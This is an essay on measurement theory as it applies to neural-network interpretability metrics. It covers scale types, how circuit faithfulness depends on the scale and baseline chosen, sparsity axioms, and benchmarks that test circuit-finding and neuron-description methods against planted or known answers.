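In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Seven years of debate produced no agreement. One member insisted that numerical laws about sensation were meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add two sensations together. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. Stevens was a psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case. He counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement, and sorted scales into four types by how far the numbers can change without losing information:

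| Scale | What an observer can establish | Allowed changes | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | These two heads belong to different groups |
| Ordinal | Which has more | Any change that keeps the order | This description is better than that one |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | This gap is twice as large as that one |
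| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive number | This one has twice as much as that one |

Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale. Its zero is arbitrary, so whether one day is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale used. The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Differences can still be compared, since a rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15 °C in either system. Length is a ratio scale because zero always means no length, and only the unit is open to choice.

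The ratings from 0 to 3 that some auto-interpretability scores use are probably ordinal. Suppose a judge model rates one description 0, 0 and 3 on three texts, and another 0, 1 and 1. The first has the higher average, 1.00 against 0.67. But if the ratings record only an order, they could equally be numbered 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, and then the second has the higher average, 1.33 against 1.00. The second has the higher median under both numberings. Using more ratings doesn't solve the problem. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, points out that adding up ordinal ratings may make their distribution look more normal, but that this doesn't show whether two differences are equal.

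A score's scale type also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A circuit with 100 edges has twice as many edges as one with 50, but nobody has shown that its mechanism is twice as complicated, so edge count may be only an ordinal measure of complexity. If some mechanisms with many edges are simple, it may not even be ordinal.

### What the numbers have to represent

Stevens would accept any consistent rule for assigning numbers to objects. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* from 1971 onwards, requires the arithmetic to match a pattern in the objects themselves. Luce and Suppes summarize the theory in *Representational Measurement Theory*.

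A score can rank objects by a property only if the property puts them in order. This requires that for any two objects, one has at least as much of the property as the other, and that if a has at least as much as b, and b has at least as much as c, then a has at least as much as c. If attention head A looks more specialized than head B on computer code but less specialized on prose, there may be no overall order for a score to represent.

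For numbers to mean more than order, there has to be some further structure, and the classic kind is a way of combining objects. People can lay rods end to end, for example. Writing a∘b for the combination of a and b, and ≽ for "at least as long as", length is a function f with

$$f(a) \ge f(b) \iff a \succcurlyeq b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b)$$

Luce and Suppes list conditions under which such a function exists. The order and grouping of the rods must not affect their combined length. If a is at least as long as b, it must remain so when the same rod is added to each. Adding a rod must always increase the length, and enough copies of a short rod must match any long one. These conditions, together with a technical one that guarantees small enough rods, imply that f exists and that any two versions of it differ only by a multiplier. Length is therefore a ratio scale because of testable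 facts about rods.

Researchers can combine attention heads by ablating them together. Suppose that ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and ablating head B lowers it by 0.4. Ablating head C alone has no effect, but C compensates for B when B is ablated. Ablating A and C together then lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while ablating B and C together lowers it by 2.0. A matters more than B when C is intact but less when C is ablated, which violates the condition that adding the same head to each must preserve their order. No importance scores for single heads can therefore both preserve the heads' order and add up to the joint effects. A researcher can still say that one ablation did twice as much damage as another, but not that one head is twice as important in general.

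If researchers hold a transformer's normalization step fixed, they can meaningfully say that one head's direct contribution to the logit difference is twice another's. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the model normalizes and then uses to compute each logit as a weighted sum. With the normalization fixed, the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference add up.

Some properties can be measured without any way of combining objects. Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 that observing how two factors jointly affect an order can be enough. For example, the damage to a model's predictions might depend on how much noise a researcher adds to an attention head and on the type of text. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, gives conditions under which each noise level and each type of text can be assigned a number so that the sums reproduce the order of the damage. One condition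 is that if one noise level does more damage than another on one type of text, it must do more damage on every type. Another is that if noise level a with text type z does the same damage as c with y, and c with x does the same as b with z, then a with x must do the same as b with y. Additivity requires this because adding the two equalities and cancelling c and z leaves a + x = b + y.

When these and some further conditions hold, both factors have interval scales. The conditions are demanding for an interpretability metric, but networks are well suited to testing them because researchers can try every combination of the factors on the same model.

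### What "recovers 87%" means

Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and a circuit has 3.10. The logit difference is the log-odds between the two answers, meaning the logarithm of how many times more probable the right one is. A researcher could equally well report the odds themselves, or the probability of the right answer if these two are the only options:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
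|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds** | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| **Odds** | 35.2 | 22.2 | 63% |
| **Probability** | 0.972 | 0.957 | 98% |

All three rows describe the same circuit on the same prompt, and anyone can convert one row into another. Depending on which row it reports, a paper could call the circuit mediocre or nearly perfect, and its arithmetic would be correct in either case.

The fuller definition of faithfulness also subtracts the value that remains when researchers ablate everything. This value depends on how they ablate. Moving it changes the result again:

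| Log-odds with everything ablated | Recovery in log-odds | Recovery in odds | Recovery in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | 63% | 98% |
| 0 | 87% | 62% | 97% |
| 1 | 82% | 60% | 94% |
| 2 | 71% | 53% | 83% |

Subtracting a baseline cancels any constant added to all the log-odds, so the percentage requires only an interval scale. In the same way, a room at 20 °C is 20% of the way from water's freezing point to its boiling point, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But everyone uses the same freezing and boiling points, whereas one team may ablate with zeros and another with averages. Readers can't convert one team's percentage into the other's unless the papers report the underlying values.

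"The circuit recovers 87% of the model's behaviour" is not meaningful as it stands, because its truth depends on an unstated scale and baseline. "On this prompt, the circuit's log-odds are 87% of the full model's" is meaningful, because log-odds have a natural zero, where the two answers are equally probable, and changing the base of the logarithm multiplies both values by the same number. It is also meaningful to say that the circuit gets 82% of the way, in log-odds, from a stated baseline to the full model.

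Claims about order are safer. If two circuits both fall short of the full model on a prompt, the one closer in log-odds is also closer in odds and in probability. This may not hold if one of them overshoots. For example, if the full model has log-odds of 3.56, a circuit with 4.00 is slightly closer than one with 3.10, but in odds it is further away, by 19.4 against 13.0.

When scores are averaged over prompts, switching from log-odds to probability can also reverse the order of two circuits. Suppose circuit A has log-odds of 6 and 0 on two prompts, and circuit B has 2.5 on both. A has the higher average log-odds, 3 against 2.5, but B has the higher average probability, 92% against 75%. Since faithfulness scores are usually averages over many prompts, such reversals could easily matter in practice.

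Log-odds are probably the best choice for questions about mechanism, because direct contributions are additive on that scale. Probabilities are better for finding out how often the circuit would give the right answer.

### Selectivity and the zero of an activation

Using the class selectivity index presupposes that zero activation means something, because adding a constant to every activation changes the score. A neuron with a mean activation of 4 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the others scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. Multiplying every activation by ten gives 30/50, which is still 0.6. Adding 5 to every activation gives (9 − 6)/(9 + 6), or 0.2, although the gap between the classes is the same as before.

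The index is reasonable in the many networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron at zero is off and passes nothing on. It makes much less sense where activations can be strongly negative. With mean activations of 2 and −1, the index equals 3, which is outside its supposed range, and with means of 1 and −1 it requires dividing by zero.

In a layer without a function like ReLU, the zero point of a neuron's activation can be arbitrary. An engineer could add 5 to the activation on every input and adjust the constants in the next layer to compensate. The network would compute exactly what it did before, but the neuron's selectivity index would fall. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations avoids the problem, because shifting or rescaling the activations doesn't change this ratio.

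### Changing the scale and changing the network

The engineer's adjustment is different from a change of units, although both can change the numbers in the same way. Luce and Suppes give the example of a cube whose sides are 4 yards long. Describing the sides as 12 feet long and stretching them to 12 yards both multiply the number by three, but only stretching changes the cube. Luce and Suppes think that confusing the two prolonged the debate about Stevens's scales for years.

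Conclusions drawn from an interpretability metric should hold under any allowed change of scale, since such a change alters only the numbers. A score meant to describe what a network computes should also stay the same when the weights change in ways that leave the computation the same.

A ReLU layer offers a simple example of the second requirement. For any positive number k, ReLU(kz) equals k × ReLU(z). An engineer can therefore multiply everything that goes into a neuron by ten, divide its outgoing weights by ten, and leave the network's outputs unchanged on every possible input:

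| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight and constant | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 |
| Activation when the input is 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 9 | 9 |

The neuron's class selectivity and the effect of ablating it stay the same, but its average activation is ten times as large. The sum of the squares of the three parameters rises from 14 to about 500, and the number of parameters above 0.5 falls from three to two. Any measure of complexity or importance built on such quantities could change a lot while the function stays the same.

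A metric can meet one requirement and fail the other. "Neuron A is more active than neuron B" stays true under any change of units applied to both neurons, but rescaling B alone can reverse it. Rescaling neurons in a ReLU layer does not change a circuit's faithfulness, but the claim that the circuit "recovers 87%" depends on whether the researcher used log-odds or odds.

The second requirement can also help researchers choose an ablation method. If they can shift a neuron's activations without changing the network's function, the effect of replacing the activations with zero depends on the shift, because zero then corresponds to a different original value. Replacing them with their average has the same effect before and after the shift.

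Not every score has to be equal for two networks that compute the same function. Such networks can respond differently to further training or to rounding their weights, and a score that measures either response should be allowed to differ between them.

### Stating requirements in advance

Researchers can also begin by writing down how a score for some property ought to behave, and then check candidate formulas against the list. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, did this for sparsity, which a list of numbers has when a few entries account for most of the total. Interpretability researchers use the term constantly, especially for sparse autoencoders. Hurley and Rickard took four of their six properties from work on inequality of wealth, which explains some of the names:

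| Property | What should happen to sparsity |
|---|---|
| Robin Hood | It falls when a larger entry gives some of its value to a smaller one, without their order reversing |
| Scaling | It stays the same when all entries are multiplied by one positive number |
| Rising Tide | It falls when all entries rise by the same amount, unless they were all equal |
| Cloning | It stays the same when the list is joined to an exact copy of itself |
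| Bill Gates | It rises when an entry that is already large enough grows further |
| Babies | It rises when the list gains a zero |

They tested 15 common measures, giving a proof or a counterexample for each property. Only the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, passed all six. With N entries sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

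The two measures most familiar from sparse autoencoders did badly. Counting the zeros (or, equivalently for lists of fixed length, the nonzero entries) passed only Scaling and Babies. Adding up the entries, with a smaller total counting as sparser, passed only Rising Tide. Both fail Robin Hood. Moving 1 from the largest entry of [0, 1, 3, 5] to a smaller one gives [0, 2, 3, 4]. Both lists contain one zero and add up to 9, so neither measure changes, while the Gini index falls from 0.47 to 0.36.

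The properties overlap, so passing all six is less impressive than it sounds. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling also has Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies. They also concede that Cloning is debatable. The Hoyer measure, another common choice, fails only Cloning. It gives 0.48 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and 0.37 for the same list repeated twice.

Whether a measure of attention focus should satisfy Cloning depends on whether "focused" refers to the number of positions a head attends to or the share of them. A head that attends to one position out of 10 has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads its attention equally over 10 positions out of 100 has an entropy of 2.30 nats. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the number of positions available gives 0 and 0.5, so the first head appears more focused by either measure. Subtracting the entropy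 from that logarithm instead gives 2.30 for both heads, as Cloning requires, because each uses a tenth of the positions available. A paper that describes heads as focused should define which meaning it uses.

Requirements can also conflict. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) adds several, including that sparsity should be greatest when all entries but one are zero. If that maximum must be the same for lists of every length, no measure can also satisfy Babies, because adding a zero to a list with one nonzero entry would have to raise a score already at its maximum.

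Even the Gini index can fail the requirement that a score stay the same under function-preserving changes. Its Scaling property covers multiplying all entries by the same number, not rescaling a single neuron. If four ReLU neurons each have an activation of 1, their Gini index is 0. Multiplying one activation by ten and dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by ten raises the index to 0.52 without changing the network's function.

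Axioms are an easy way to rule out bad formulas before anyone runs an experiment, but they can't justify naming a formula after a broader concept such as interpretability. The Gini index, for example, may be an excellent measure of sparsity but a poor indicator of whether the items in a dictionary are easy to understand.

### Should scale types restrict statistics?

Stevens thought that researchers should in principle use only statistics whose meaning survives the changes a scale allows, which rules out means for ordinal data. Many statisticians disagreed. The most famous reply is a story in Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so they are nominal. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are suspiciously low, and the professor asks a statistician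 whether this could be due to chance.

The statistician horrifies the professor by averaging the football numbers. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. With 1,600 numbers, this difference is ten standard errors, and random sampling would produce one that large less than 1% of the time, whatever the distribution. When the professor protests that nobody may do this with football numbers, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws over a billion samples of the same size, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's.

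The statistician is right about the machine, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that this is not a counterexample to Stevens. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion is about bias in the machine, which they argue the mean measures on an interval scale. Their argument seems right, and it also applies to interpretability. A change in the average of a judge model's 0-to-3 ratings can be good evidence that somebody altered the judge, even if the averages are a poor guide to which description is better.

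Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object on more practical grounds to banning statistics by scale type. Their main argument is that "it does not work", since researchers have often learned useful things from forbidden calculations. Stevens allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for means of ordinal data because they so often led to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson add that real data often don't fit the four types. For example, a percentage that runs from 0 to 100 has a true zero, like a ratio scale, but 60% of a network's edges can't be doubled because the scale stops at 100.

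People who evaluate search engines have had a similar argument. Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Norbert Fuhr argued that many standard measures of search quality are not interval scales, so averaging them over queries can mislead. One such measure is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, so a drop from first to second counts three times as much as a drop from second to third. Alistair Moffat defended averaging, arguing that the scores are meant to represent how useful the results are to the searcher. Averaging is fine if they do, but that is a claim about construct validity and needs evidence.

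Banning averages of ordinal scores outright would be a mistake. Williams concludes that researchers may do better to examine the statistical assumptions of an analysis than to limit themselves to Stevens's list. Still, critics of the ban have mostly defended tests and averages as useful tools, and that defense does little to support a claim like "twice as selective". To check whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary scale, a researcher who has the log-odds for every prompt can recompute faithfulness in odds and probabilities in a few minutes and report whether the ranking of circuits changes.

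The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic doubt about whether psychological attributes are quantities at all. Williams describes the classical theory of measurement that Michell has written about, in which measuring something means estimating its ratio to a unit. For example, a person's height might be 185 times the length of a centimetre. Only some attributes have magnitudes that stand in ratios, and on this view Stevens's nominal and ordinal scales are not measurement. It is an open question whether specialization has such magnitudes. Heads may differ in which functions they serve and how those functions overlap, without there being any single amount of specialization. If so, a list of each head's functions would be more informative than any score.

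*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes requiring researchers to state such assumptions openly. For every measurement claim about an AI system, they would have to specify the objects and the relations between them, the numbers used, the rule that links the two, and the changes of scale that preserve the meaning. Perrier suggests that leaderboard ranks are ordinal, while training time and energy use are on ratio scales, and warns that some properties may not put systems in a single order, because one system does better on some tasks and worse on others. The proposal is an outline with no worked measurements so far.

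For faithfulness, most of the declaration would be easy to write. The objects are ablated versions of a model, the numbers are percentages, and the rule is the formula. The relation would be hard to specify, because researchers would have to say, without referring to the score, what makes one circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's than another's. They would need to do this before they could say which changes of scale are allowed.

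## Tests in which the right answer is known

Most properties that interpretability metrics are named after have no criterion, but researchers can sometimes create one. They can build a network that works in a way they have chosen, or find parts of an ordinary network whose function nobody doubts. They then use the metric to score the true answer and some false ones. A valid metric should rank the true answer highest.

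Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a score that can't distinguish the right answer from an obvious error is unlikely to do better where nobody knows the right answer. A score may pass and still miss errors that the researchers didn't think to include.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics of how well a written description fits a neuron. All of them compare the neuron's activation on each input with whether the input contains the described concept.

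Suppose a neuron responds to pets. A researcher shows the network pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the neuron. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit a proposed description of the neuron. Precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that fit the description, activate the neuron, or both.

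| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| **Pet** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" the same score as "dog" or "cat". Only IoU gives the right description a higher score than all the others. The most common way of checking descriptions may be to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish the right description from one that is too broad.

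Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. Both start with labels marking the inputs where the right concept is present. The missing-labels test deletes each label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs to roughly double the total, which imitates a description that is too broad. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs have the label, each of the other 9,900 gets one with a probability of about 1%.

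Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They ran both tests on real neurons in image and language models, and on simulated neurons whose activations matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by that much for more than 90% of neurons in each of the four cases.

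Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
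| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Most of the failures occur when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and a description fits exactly those ten. Adding ten false labels only lowers accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and description agree, from 100% to 99.9%. The same ten labels lower IoU from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test when more than 10% of inputs contained the concept. The problem is therefore worst for sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages each latent to be active on few inputs.

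The mean activation difference is a neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on all the others. For a neuron's preferred class, this is the numerator of the class selectivity index. Both measures have the weakness that they can barely change when half of a concept's labels are missing. Suppose 10,000 pictures include ten of dogs, and a neuron is equally active on those ten and inactive on the rest. Its selectivity for dogs is 1, and deleting the label "dog" from five of the pictures lowers it only to 0.999.

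Correlation passed both tests when inputs were sampled at random, but it failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the inputs that activate the neuron most. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI sampled inputs this way in 2023 when they scored automatic descriptions of a language model's neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept is present in one input in 1,000, doubling the labels has only about a 2% chance of putting a false label on any of the 25 random inputs. An auto-interpretability score computed this way can therefore be high for a description that is much too broad.

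Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as "necessary (not sufficient)", which seems right, since a fall of just over 0.001 is a very low bar. They also ran a harder test on neurons of known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where training assigns one class to each neuron. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description, and measured how consistently the correct pairings came out on top. On their scale, 1 is perfect and random scores would get about 0:

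| Metric | Result | Passed the first two tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 | Yes |
| F1-score and IoU | 0.81 | Yes |
| Precision | 0.80 | No |
| Recall | 0.67 | No |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 | No |

Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing the missing-labels test. The difficulty of a known-answer test depends on its wrong answers, and most of the wrong candidates here were probably unrelated to the neuron's class, so precision's bias towards narrow descriptions had little chance to show.

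Correlation is the safer of the two leading metrics. The other, cosine similarity, turned out to be very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so it depends on where zero lies, which can be arbitrary. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the average first.

These results are less informative about hidden neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things and have no single right description. They also concern only what activates a neuron, so a description could be perfect by this standard and still leave out the neuron's effect on the output.

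### Networks with a planted mechanism

For circuits, researchers can know the right answer by building the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to a transformer's attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately.

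One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the right answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block first marks each letter as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. The network has two more blocks, which do nothing. Each of the program's two variables has its own dimension in the running total that passes between blocks, so researchers know what each number means.

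The network's one working head attends equally to every letter so far, so its attention entropy is as high as possible, even though the head was built to perform exactly one function.

However, compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, as trained networks seem to do. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain specified circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs, and the last was a simplified circuit for predicting "Mary" after "John gave a drink to".

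Their training method imposes three requirements:

1. The network must give the right output.
2. Each component in the planned circuit must do its assigned step. To check this, the training procedure replaces the component's activation with its value from another input, makes the same replacement in the program, and compares the two outputs.
3. Replacing the activation of any other component in this way must leave the output right.

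An earlier method lacked the third requirement, so components outside the planned circuit could also influence the output of networks that satisfied the first two. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they met the second and third requirements on 100% of validation examples. The resulting weights had a distribution much closer to that of normally trained networks.

Even so, the planted answer depends somewhat on how one checks it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but other components also mattered under zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros. One likely reason is that training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which swapping or averaging leaves unchanged but zeroing removes. They concede that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many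 researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### Do the methods find what was planted?

Methods for finding circuits usually give every edge a score. If researchers know the true circuit, they can compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect method gives 1.

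Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off without harming performance (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge, did poorly. A refinement that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC.

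The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect, and suggest that this could have handicapped some gradient-based methods. This weakens their argument that the benchmark is a "worst-case analysis", in which a method that fails on such small networks will also fail on large language models. A method could fail here because of the artificial training and still work on an ordinary model. A method that succeeds here may also fail on a language model, because each planted network performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many.

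For the same reason, these networks are of little use for testing a specialization score. Such a test would require networks in which some heads have one planted function and others have several. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future work could plant many circuits in each model.

For *MIB*, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another network of this kind, with six layers and a planted circuit for the "Mary and John" task. They did this because nobody knows in advance the best possible faithfulness in an ordinary model, whereas with a known circuit they could count correct and incorrect edges. The best method, a version of attribution patching with averaged gradients, had an AUROC of 0.81.

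More surprisingly, measuring the effect of every edge exactly, rather than estimating it from gradients, gave an AUROC of only 0.28. Yet the same method ranked first when Mueller and colleagues judged circuits in GPT-2, a small language model, by how closely the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. They suggest two explanations for the uneven results. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together. I would not draw conclusions from small differences between the other methods, because the test used only one planted network and random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44.

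In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) scored methods by both average precision and behavioural gap on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. Average precision measures how well a method recovers the planted edges. The behavioural gap measures how far the faithfulness of a method's circuits is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Their own method learns to recognize circuit edges by training on other networks whose circuits are known.

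| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | Behavioural gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| Attribution patching | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.352 | 0.138 |

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether faithfulness indicates that a circuit is correct. Methods that score well in one column generally score well in the other, but subnetwork probing on nodes reproduces behaviour better than two methods that recover more of the planted circuit. The comparison is also between methods, so it doesn't show that the more faithful of two circuits for the same network is usually closer to the correct one.

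When a circuit contains few of a network's edges, a method can have a high AUROC and still pick many wrong edges. Tan and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.946, but when they limited it to circuits no larger than the planted one, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall 0.46. The planted circuit typically contained 5.7% of the edges. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges first, then the 50 right ones, then the rest. Its AUROC is 0.947, although none of its top 50 edges is correct. AUROC also failed the extra-labels test for neurons, so papers on planted circuits should report precision and recall as well.

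Tan and colleagues also found that InterpBench has fewer independent tests than networks. They excluded 48 networks because these had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because its released model was defective.

### Checking every step of an explanation

With a planted circuit, researchers know which components matter, but an explanation also covers what each component does. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for judging such an explanation, which it treats as a program with one step for each component of the network. The researcher has to supply a rule for translating activations into the program's symbols and another for translating symbols back into activations.

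| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state after its first few steps and the network's translated state at the same point |
| Component equivalence | The result of one step and of the corresponding component, when both start from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output before and after the program's first few steps replace the corresponding components |
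| Component replaceability | The network's final output before and after a single step replaces its component |

For each axiom, the error rate is the share of inputs on which the match fails. Checking components separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could together be wrong on up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and can be true if some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies them all. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check particular choices of true and false, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is strongly active.

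They compared two accounts of what the neurons check. In the simpler one, a neuron becomes active if any choice in a certain set satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow some choices to reduce a neuron's activity:

| | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Error in the final output | 0.3% | 1.3% |

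A score based only on outputs, such as circuit faithfulness, would favour the simple account, even though that account is clearly worse at predicting what the neurons do.

An explanation's error rate under the axioms can depend heavily on the researcher's choice of translation. The explanation of the first layer has an error rate close to zero if "A or B" and "B or A" count as the same clause, and 85% if they count as different. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order makes little difference to the second layer, but other cases are less clear. Palumbo and colleagues also examined a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). It matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same later effects, but failed on essentially every input when they rounded the values to one decimal place.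 They consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### When several answers are right

These tests usually assume that there is one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines that assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

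The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched their activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like the steps of either one when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

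As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

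These totals probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the 85 circuits may be the same mechanism with an unnecessary connection added, since such a circuit can still get every answer right. The same algorithm in different neurons also counts as a separate explanation. A more troubling result is that two different algorithms both fitted one network perfectly, so even a perfect score on the usual criteria isn't enough to tell which algorithm the network uses.

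This also complicates scoring against planted circuits, since a method may get a lower score for finding a different circuit that works equally well. The third requirement in InterpBench's training should make such alternatives rarer, but Tan and colleagues note that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the planted edges.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This is a good defence of using a circuit as a tool, but a poor one of calling it "the mechanism" or of treating a property of one circuit, such as its number of edges, as a property of the network.

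Another reply is that different circuits may amount to the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, taken from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits came from inputs with rarer or more common words. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

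As a known-answer test, that study trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Its procedure correctly found differences in both structure and function, so its failure to find functional differences between the 75 circuits is fairly convincing. However, the procedure compared whole circuits and did not test whether one circuit could support several incompatible interpretations, which was the larger source of explanations in the XOR network.

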